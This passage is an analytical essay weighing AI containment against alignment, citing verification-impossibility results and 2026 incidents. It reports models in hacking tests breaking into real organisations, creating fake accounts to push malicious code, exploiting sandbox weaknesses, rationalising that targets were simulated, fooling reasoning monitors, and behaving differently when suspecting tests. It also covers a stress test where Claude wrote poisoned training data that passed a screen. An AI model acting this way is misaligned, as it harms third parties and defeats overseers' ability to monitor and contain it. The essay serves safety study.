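Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a checker covering an unlimited range of inputs can meet any two of these requirements but not all three: never approve a misaligned AI, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. Exact methods can be right every time but may take exponentially long. Faster methods can avoid false approvals, but only for a limited range of inputs. Ordinary test scores are quick and needn't reject any aligned AI, but they can let misaligned ones through.

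Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because they have limited memory and precision. The obstacle for these models is time, since even simple questions about a neural network belong to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

Agarwal uses an AI defined by a single number, its threshold, to show the limits of testing. The AI receives numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs yes for every number above the threshold. It counts as aligned if it outputs yes for at least 95% of them, so its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. An AI with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tests no number in that range can't tell them apart. However the tester spaces *n* tests, they leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide, so nine tests leave a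 gap of at least 0.1.

This example is less discouraging than it looks, because a tester who knows the standard can ask about 0.05, and that one question separates the two AIs. Agarwal's general bound allows the standard to fall in the worst possible place for the questions already chosen. Real AIs are much harder to test because nobody knows where to look. But people who have an AI's code don't have to rely on its answers alone, and in this example they could read the threshold.

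Agarwal's own experiment shows that examining a network's internals can prove something about infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of work. The network took two numbers and was meant to output at least 0.5 whenever both were between 0.5 and 1. A program that calculates limits on a network's output proved this for up to 49% of that region. The result was inconclusive for areas of 64% or more. The network was tiny, though, and the rule was far simpler than any rule about human welfare.

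Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to the workaround that Melo and colleagues propose. People might certify one finite system, but no procedure can determine, for every safety rule, whether it holds across all possible finite computers. That is true, but people only need a guarantee for the computers they use. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that such a guarantee is possible in principle, though obtaining it could take far too long.

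An AI that rewrites itself is a bigger problem. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can always tell whether the next version will be safe, even if the present one is. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through a change. Having a second AI check the first doesn't solve this, because a second AI able to do so would need checking too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only an AI that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety.

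This conclusion applies to AIs that are allowed to change themselves in any way. Their makers could instead allow only changes that have been proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but points out that the AI then loses some of its ability to improve. Containment has an advantage here, because a proof like Moon and Varshney's doesn't depend on assumptions about the AI. It still holds after the AI has rewritten itself, provided the AI can't alter the box.

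*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses Turing's result, together with Gödel's incompleteness theorems about the limits of formal proof, to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. Like Yampolskiy's proof, this argument does not show whether the unpredictable steps lead to a bad result.

Many people would accept a very small risk. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, proofs against perfect safety also rule out safety with a small margin of error. Whether they do depends on which errors count. If an AI completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, people can be about 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of that kind, though no number of successes would show that it never fails. Großmann warns that rare failures add up. An AI that fails at 1 in 1,000 tasks would fail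 about 1,000 times in a million tasks. The estimate also doesn't apply to a new kind of task, such as one that gives the AI its first real chance to take over.

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves a limit on communication rather than on checking. When people and AIs must approximately agree on a list of objectives, enough objectives or enough parties create a communication overhead that no amount of computing power can avoid. This overhead doesn't make agreement impossible, and language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Still, the result counts against trying to align an AI with everything humans value. It counts much less against modest alignment, which involves fewer objectives, and it doesn't affect a box that enforces one simple rule, because nobody has to teach the box human values.

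### Arvan's case against alignment

Marcus Arvan argues, without relying on the halting problem, that the results of any finite set of tests are consistent with many different goals. In Scientific American he adds that giving the AI a goal such as doing what is best for humanity doesn't help, because it may have learned a different interpretation that matches the intended one in every test. He thinks looking inside a model is no better. Anthropic has isolated millions of concepts in one of its language models, but he denies that this shows what the model has really learned or how it will behave in new conditions. He concludes that alignment is "a fool's errand" as a safety goal. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a related formal result that behavioural tests can't identify whether a model is aligned if it may know when someone is evaluating it.

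Arvan is right about tests of behaviour, but looking inside a model can provide a different kind of evidence. Two models that give the same answers in every test but would act differently later must differ in their code or learned numbers. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably, and an AI might form a bad plan only later, by reasoning about a new situation. These are serious obstacles, but they don't prove that no inspection could ever work.

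Arvan would treat AIs as societies treat people, using police, armies and social practices to encourage good behaviour and deter bad. Bostrom classes such incentives as a kind of capability control. But no finite record of success can prove that deterrence will keep working either, since an AI might obey the police only until it is strong enough to ignore them. Deterrence works on people partly because no one person is stronger than everyone else combined, and a superintelligence might be. So if the lack of proof makes alignment infeasible as a safety goal, it also makes deterrence infeasible.

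## What tests and incidents with current models show

Today's AI systems outdo experts at some tasks, but they aren't superintelligent, because they don't outdo experts at nearly all intellectual work. We therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether a box would hold a superintelligence or whether a superintelligence would have the right goals, but we can tell whether the premises of the escape argument and the parity argument are true of real systems. Both arguments depend on people overlooking things, and the people who tested AI in 2026 overlooked several things.

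### Models that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which a model broke into real organisations' systems during a test of its hacking ability. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The details in the table come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

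| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's live database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
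| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its target shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. Although the searchers knew what they were looking for, they missed some records, including the one containing the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

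Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN (2026) reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (2026) reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

OpenAI's case was closer to the escape that Vinge imagined. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. The models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the models that did this as acting autonomously. In a milder case, an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't meant to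 reach. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

### The open connection and the decision to use it

TechSpot reported that Anthropic blamed its first three incidents on a "failure of operational security" and also accepted that its models were not "perfectly aligned". These are separate faults, the first in containment and the second in the models' alignment.

Anthropic's test environments were left connected to the internet through ordinary human error, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if they had been cut off as intended. This supports the escape argument's premise that a box has exits its keepers haven't noticed. It is weak evidence for the premise that the AI searches for exits better than its keepers do, because a careful engineer could have found this one by checking the connection. OpenAI's case and the sandbox weakness are better evidence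 for that premise, since a model found something its keepers had missed, but they don't show that the keepers couldn't have found it.

Better safeguards would probably have contained these models. Anthropic ran the tests without the filters it puts on its public models, and later found that one set of those filters would have blocked the three incidents it has studied closely. Its new monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. So the incidents show that people contained current models poorly, but not that they were unable to do better.

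People sometimes give a contained AI outside access on purpose. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test so that it had the same tools as a real attacker. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

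The case illustrates the premise that a useful AI needs a channel to the outside world. AISI wanted to know what the model could do with an attacker's tools, and the most direct way to find out was to provide them. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute afterwards paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, so some of the access had been convenient but unnecessary.

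UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the model's behaviour as a separate contributing cause. A test environment should prevent harm no matter how the model behaves, but a well-aligned model wouldn't use an open connection to attack strangers.

### What the models did with evidence that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were mostly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

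In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 each saw one piece of the information the original had received, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its steps. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

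The researchers also replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The extra evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It avoided its original route in every replay only when it was told outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

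Instructions worked, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to leave other systems alone was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

Anthropic identifies two faults here: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no sign that the models were hiding what they did, working with other AIs or pursuing any goal beyond the exercise.

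LeCun objected to the escape argument's premise about motive because AIs need not care about survival or want to dominate anyone. These models showed no sign of either and still went outside, because what they needed for the task seemed to be there. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, and it means an AI can have a reason to leave its box without any wish for freedom.

Small changes to the task could remove that reason. The internal research model had begun its attacks after its assigned target shut down, leaving it with a task it couldn't finish. When researchers replayed the incident and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of finding its target gone. They also ran replays without that option, starting from the point where the model had originally recognised a real company and stopped. It backed off within ten steps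 in only 5.5% of those replays, so its decision to stop in the real incident may have been luck.

### A flaw that the tests before release had missed

The incidents support the parity argument more directly than the escape argument. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model records that the company had rated Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". The card was published six days before the first three incidents became public.

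The tests missed the problem because nobody had thought of the situation that brought it out. Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. This is what we would expect from the parity argument's third premise, which concerns situations the makers never considered.

Both faults were only partly unforeseen, though. Anthropic had already seen milder versions and described them in public, but it had not foreseen how severe they could become. Although the severe versions were hard to find in advance, they were not hard to recognise once Anthropic knew about them, and it could then build tests for them.

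Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the parity argument almost directly. It claims that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely in the company's models, citing experience with earlier models, knowledge of how it trained these ones, and its own tests. For severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The incidents are of this second kind, since Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. They are therefore weak evidence that a model is pervasively misaligned, but good evidence that a mostly well-behaved model can have a serious flaw nobody has found.

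In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the behaviour was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In another AISI test, which an error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. AISI says this set off a security alert and did no damage.

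### A different model in the same weak box

Anthropic has also compared several models in a sandbox that it deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

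The box was deliberately weak, so stronger containment can't explain the drop in escapes. A loss of ability is also unlikely, because METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can check. If the newer model was better able to get out but did so far less often, the obvious explanation is that its inclinations had changed.

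That reading supports Bailey's side of the exchange with Falkovich. Anthropic didn't have to find and close each escape route, because the newer model mostly didn't use them. According to the escape argument, more capable models will be harder to contain if their motives stay the same. Here the more capable model escaped less often, so it matters a great deal whether developers can change the motives.

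Other evidence suggests that they can, at least partly. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. But adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning on a test that the training hadn't used, which suggests that the models learned more than to avoid the examples they were corrected on.

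A rate of 3.1% is still too high for containment to depend on. If a model had 50 independent opportunities like those in the test, it would have about a 79% chance of misusing at least one (1 − 0.969⁵⁰). The sandbox was deliberately weak, which probably makes this figure higher than it would be in practice, but real agents also get far more than 50 opportunities.

### Models that suspect a test

Another possible reason for the improvement is that the newer models are better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst, but disagree over whether the later models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being tested.

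Evaluation awareness is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and had an AI judge how far any awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. According to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the judge linked awareness to an actual choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is a narrower measure than the 96%, which counts cases in which a model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this seems to have made a difference. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how large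 the difference was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misuses outside credentials in 39% of scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected a test 92% of the time, its overall misuse rate would be 8% × 39%, or about 3.1%. A model with the same tendency to misuse credentials as Mythos 5 could therefore get Mythos 5.2's score just by suspecting tests often enough, and AISI's 96% figure shows that this much suspicion is possible.

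The comparison with Opus 5.5 is weak evidence against this worst case. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the weakened sandbox as Mythos 5.2, although awareness seems to have shaped its choices less often. If awareness explained most of the improvement, we might expect a bigger gap between their results. The evidence is weak because the awareness figures and the sandbox figures come from different tests.

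Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation as a reason to attack, and in the recreated incident the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks its character is being tested, but it may see no reason to avoid harm if it thinks nothing around it is real. Test results might therefore exaggerate the danger in some settings and hide it in others.

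Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody has shown how much. This uncertainty supports the parity argument's conclusion that passing tests is weak evidence of good goals, even if the model isn't scheming and merely behaves differently when it suspects a test.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic tested monitors that read what a model writes to itself as it works for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected. That is bad for both approaches, since containment depends on monitors to guard the AI and alignment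 depends on them to find flaws in its goals.

### Training data that passed the screen

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) gives a direct example of misalignment that a safety check failed to predict. Developers screen training data to remove anything that might teach a model bad behaviour. In this stress test, researchers at Anthropic told Claude to write data that would pass such a screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

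The result supports the parity argument's second premise, that nobody can list all the ways a model's goals could go wrong. The screen presumably covered the kinds of bad data its designers had thought of, but there were other kinds. The result doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, because Claude was trying to cause the problem, had many attempts, and was working on a small model that may be easier to mislead than a large one.

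The experiment also weakens one difference between the two arguments, that only the escape argument involves an AI searching for a way through a barrier. In the experiment, an AI searched for a way through a barrier that was part of the process for aligning another model. Developers who use AIs to write training data, or to align their successors as Clymer proposes, could face the same kind of search if one of those AIs had bad goals, and their screens would then need to be as secure as a box.

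### Hubinger on what present behaviour can settle

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that fixing every flaw described so far would not settle whether superhuman systems can be aligned. He thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned, but that developers have not yet met the problems that were expected to make alignment hard.

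One of these is supervising a system smarter than you are. When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable, they can correct it and try again. They can no longer do this once the work is too complex for them to judge. Hubinger thought in 2025 that the models of the time were still well within the range that people can check. In his view, the records might be long enough for an AI's help to be useful, but people could understand them.

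The other problem is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have encountered this problem, but only in its easy version, according to Hubinger. The misaligned models he knew of were bad at hiding their misalignment. They wrote down their bad reasoning, and researchers could expose them with made-up scenarios.

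He gives two reasons to expect misalignment to be better hidden in later models. First, more capable models will be better at concealment. Second, training may favour a different kind of character. A weak model does a bad job of acting as it imagines a real superintelligence would, so training favours simpler characters from fiction about AI, whose misbehaviour tends to be obvious. A stronger model can play the superintelligence well, and if that character is misaligned, it may hide its misalignment much better.

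Hubinger worries most about training AIs on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time, such as running a company. This training rewards gaining resources and influence, and an AI that develops its own long-term goals has the same reason to fake good behaviour as the robot that wanted to go to B. At the start of 2024, he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. At the end of 2025 it was still his main concern, and he said that developers had done too little of this kind of training to learn much about it. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which is very short compared with running a company.

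His argument doesn't show that superhuman systems will be misaligned, and his own estimates leave a good chance that they won't be. He used to give a 5–10% chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce a dangerous model, but lowered this to 1–5% after much larger models showed no sign of it. So experience with current models can count in favour of alignment when it tests the particular mechanism people were worried about.

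Hubinger had found it reassuring that misaligned models stated their bad reasoning openly, but the events of 2026 made concealment a greater concern. Mythos 5 also wrote down its reasoning, but that reasoning was misleading enough to fool a monitor and, for several weeks, to shape Anthropic's own account of what had gone wrong. Researchers later worked out that something was wrong with the reasoning by replaying the incident with small changes and comparing the model's judgements in and out of context. They could do this because they had a complete record and the model had never tried to hide its actions.

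## Relying on containment and alignment together

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were misaligned enough to attack strangers' systems, yet Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four by cutting off the internet as it had intended. Ordinary containment would therefore have been enough to hold a misaligned AI, which doesn't fit the dilemma Bailey put to Falkovich, that containment fails if an AI is misaligned and is unnecessary if it is aligned.

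### What the dilemma leaves out

The argument that an AI would escape containment is about superintelligence. The AIs built so far are weaker, and containment that works on them most of the time is better than none. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* takes a similar view of restricting an AI to answering questions. People could still be tricked by such an AI or come to depend on it, but the paper considers these AIs "strictly safer" than general ones. That seems right as long as containment doesn't make the people in charge of the AI careless.

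Alignment also comes in degrees. Some shop workers who would never break open a locked till might take money from one that somebody had left open. A cheap lock is useful against them, even though a determined thief could force it. A partly aligned AI might similarly take an easy opportunity to misbehave but not go looking for a hard one. (Current models don't always stop at a locked door, though, since OpenAI's broke out of an isolated test environment.)

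The makers also have to decide whether to use a box before they know which kind of AI they have. People buy smoke alarms even though an alarm is unnecessary if the house never catches fire and useless if a fire spreads too fast for anyone to get out. They buy them because they can't tell which houses will burn, and many fires are slow enough to escape.

### How the two risks combine

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of escaping its box and causing a disaster. The risk of disaster is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, compared with 20% without the box. If the AI becomes so capable that a misaligned one would escape and cause a disaster 99% of the time, the risk rises to 19.8%, almost as high as without the box.

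| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Risk if a misaligned AI escapes 50% of the time | Risk if it escapes 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 5% |

Halving the chance of misalignment halves the risk in both columns, whereas a box protects less as the AI gets better at escaping. This supports a weaker version of Bailey's claim, that containment matters less as AI becomes more capable. But the chance of misalignment may also rise, because according to the parity argument, a more capable AI will meet more situations that its makers never considered. If that doubled the chance of misalignment to 40%, the risk at the 99% escape rate would be 39.6%.

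Keepers can easily overestimate how reliable their boxes are. For example, 80 of 100 boxed AIs might be aligned and never try to leave, while the other 20 all try and 10 get out. The boxes would have stopped only half of the AIs that tried to leave, but because 90% of all the AIs would have stayed inside, the keepers may conclude that the boxes are 90% reliable.

Keepers may also loosen the box when an AI seems to be aligned. Suppose they move an AI to a looser box if it passes a test, a misaligned AI passes 80% of the time, and a misaligned AI escapes from the looser box 90% of the time. AIs that fail stay in the tight box, from which a misaligned AI escapes 50% of the time. The overall risk is 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 16.4%, compared with 10% if every AI had stayed in the tight box. Passing the test lowers the chance that an AI is misaligned only from 20% to about 17%, which doesn't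 justify giving up this much protection. Even if the keepers switched off every AI that failed, the test would have to catch at least 44% of misaligned AIs to keep the risk from rising above 10%.

Strict containment also makes it harder to find out whether an AI is aligned. An AI that has never had an email account can't have misused one, so its clean record is weak evidence of what it would do with access. Its operators could give it a fake account, but it might recognise the test. To get better evidence, they have to loosen the containment a little, which brings back some of the risk it was meant to prevent.

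### A fallback that nobody should need

Yudkowsky compares containment to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, a backup that isn't relied on for safety. When about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in 1979, the shell kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside. The escape argument doesn't count against building a box as this kind of backup, because the makers aren't claiming that it would hold a superintelligence.

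The comparison with a nuclear reactor makes containment look more dependable than it is. Engineers can calculate the heat and pressure that a reactor's shell has to withstand, but a misaligned AI, unlike melted fuel, might search for weaknesses in its containment. Containment would then be hardest to maintain when alignment had failed, which is when it would be needed.

The misaligned AIs that alignment work misses may also be the hardest to contain. Suppose 20 AIs are misaligned. Ten are clumsy, and one of those would escape. The other ten are cunning, and nine of those would escape. If tests catch all the clumsy AIs but none of the cunning ones, the number of misaligned AIs halves, but the number of escapes falls only from ten to nine. Reactor designers don't have this problem, because making meltdowns rarer doesn't make the remaining ones more likely to breach containment.

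### Containment as a way to gain time

Bostrom gives containment a more active role, as a temporary measure while people work on alignment. According to Danaher's IEET article, he thinks people must put any controls, whether containment or alignment, in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful for anyone to impose them. A box could therefore be most useful before then, when it still has a good chance of holding.

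Suppose people keep an AI boxed for a year, and 5% of misaligned AIs would escape in that time. If the AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, the risk of an escape is 1%. If researchers use the year to find and fix half of the remaining misalignment, the risk after release is 9.5%, for a total of 10.5%, compared with 20% if they had released the AI immediately. But if 99% of misaligned AIs would escape during the year, the total is about 19.9%, almost the same as with immediate release.

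The boxed AI might help with the research. *Superintelligence 13* mentions a scheme by Christiano for safely using an unfriendly AI to solve some kinds of problems. That would make the year more productive, though people would have to be able to check the AI's answers.

In the reading group's discussion, a political scientist objected to the way people kept saying "we". Politics always includes "them" as well, and rival states and agencies won't all be equally careful, so boxing one company's AI for a year may not gain a full year. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says that a superintelligence able to keep improving itself would need containing and aligning "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity." If so, people may never finish alignment and be able to do without the box. Bostrom's plan would then need a box that keeps working against ever more capable AIs, and the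 escape argument gives us good reason to doubt that a box would.

### Containment as a goal of its own

Falkovich wanted containment to count as much as alignment, with each supplying an independent layer of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai examine how independent such layers are likely to be. They check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. They find that the three techniques that require the fewest resources share almost all of their weaknesses. These are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one.

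Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons from the others. For example, if one method fails 20% of the time, adding a second that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 20%. Adding a containment system that fails half the time, independently of the first method, cuts the risk to 10%. Dung and Mai's comparison is exploratory and covers only alignment methods, but they think other kinds of safeguard are promising because they work so differently.

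In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers shouldn't treat limits on an AI's abilities as just part of alignment. By capability control they mean setting and enforcing boundaries on what a model may do, by choosing its training data, changing the model itself, or restricting the finished system from outside. This overlaps with Bostrom's use of the term, since removing dangerous knowledge is a kind of stunting and restricting the finished system is close to boxing. But Siddiqui and colleagues also include training a model to refuse requests, which works by changing its inclinations.

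Siddiqui and colleagues mainly argue that good behaviour depends on context. An answer suitable for a class may be harmful elsewhere, so attackers disguise harmful requests as educational ones. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want some absolute limits. For example, a model should never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason someone offers. They answer the objection that a perfectly aligned model wouldn't need such limits by saying that people need something to fall back on when alignment fails.

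They accept that these limits will be imperfect. Vaccine research needs the same knowledge of viruses that a weapon-maker would want, and a model may work out a dangerous fact from harmless ones that its developers left in. They answer that developers can still make misuse harder, which is enough to stop most realistic attackers. This is a strong argument for current models, where the attackers are people with limited time and money. It does little to answer the escape argument, because a superintelligence is the attacker most likely to overcome the extra difficulty.

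Dung and Mai's point about shared weaknesses also applies here. If developers use the same training to make a model well-behaved and to make it refuse dangerous requests, one training failure could defeat both. Limits outside the model, such as the one in Moon and Varshney's proof, are more independent, but they depend on a narrow list of permitted actions. A proof rules out very little if that list includes running any command on a computer.

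### Models that stay inside the company

Withholding a model from release may not be enough to contain it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described those models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

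An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Not releasing a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but the model can still affect the world through the staff who use it. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but that its staff used it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. If a model like that were misaligned, it could put flaws into the company's software, and perhaps into the data for later models, without being released.

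Mills's sources are anonymous, and the report can't show how many of their colleagues disagree. But the sources know about models that outsiders can't examine, and Mills adds that these models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field. If the sources are right, containing AI is already becoming difficult before it reaches superintelligence, and people can rely on containment for less time than Bostrom's plan requires.

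### Whether doubt about both supports delay

Some people doubt both approaches. Fortune (2026) quoted an industry insider named Marks, who said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview summarised by Reed (2026), the researcher Geoffrey Irving said that companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. He thought superintelligence could arrive within two or three years.

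*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the basic case for delay. Making AI safe takes time, and people will fail if they need more time than they have and refuse to slow down. Extra time could lower both the chance that an AI is misaligned and the chance that a misaligned AI escapes, and the overall risk is the product of the two. If a year's work reduced the first from 20% to 15% and the second from 50% to 40%, the overall risk would fall from 10% to 6%.

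This assumes that people can learn what they need to know by waiting. If research could never uncover the flaws they have failed to imagine, they would be no safer after ten years, and the argument would support never building a superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects that degree of pessimism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger depends on how carefully people train AIs and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, so the odds aren't fixed.

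In August, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve both the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Better security makes the weights harder for an outsider to steal and may make it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, so the company was using the delay to work on both containment and alignment.

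People who want a delay disagree about how long it should be. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If those failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

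Carlsmith thinks that two rivals may have less reason to race than people assume. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose you value a future led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 40, one where neither rushed at 70, and extinction at zero. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 (0.5 × 100) and holding back is worth 63 (0.9 × 70), so holding back is better. If the rival rushes and you don't, you get 16 (0.4 × 40), so it is better to try to get there first. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to hold back could be enough to stop the race.

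The result changes if you think a future led by the rival would be as bad as extinction. You might then value the future where neither side rushed at 50, which makes holding back together worth 45. In that case you would do better to rush even if the rival held back. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would also rush. So an agreement depends on both sides taking the risk of extinction seriously and neither dreading the other's victory too much.

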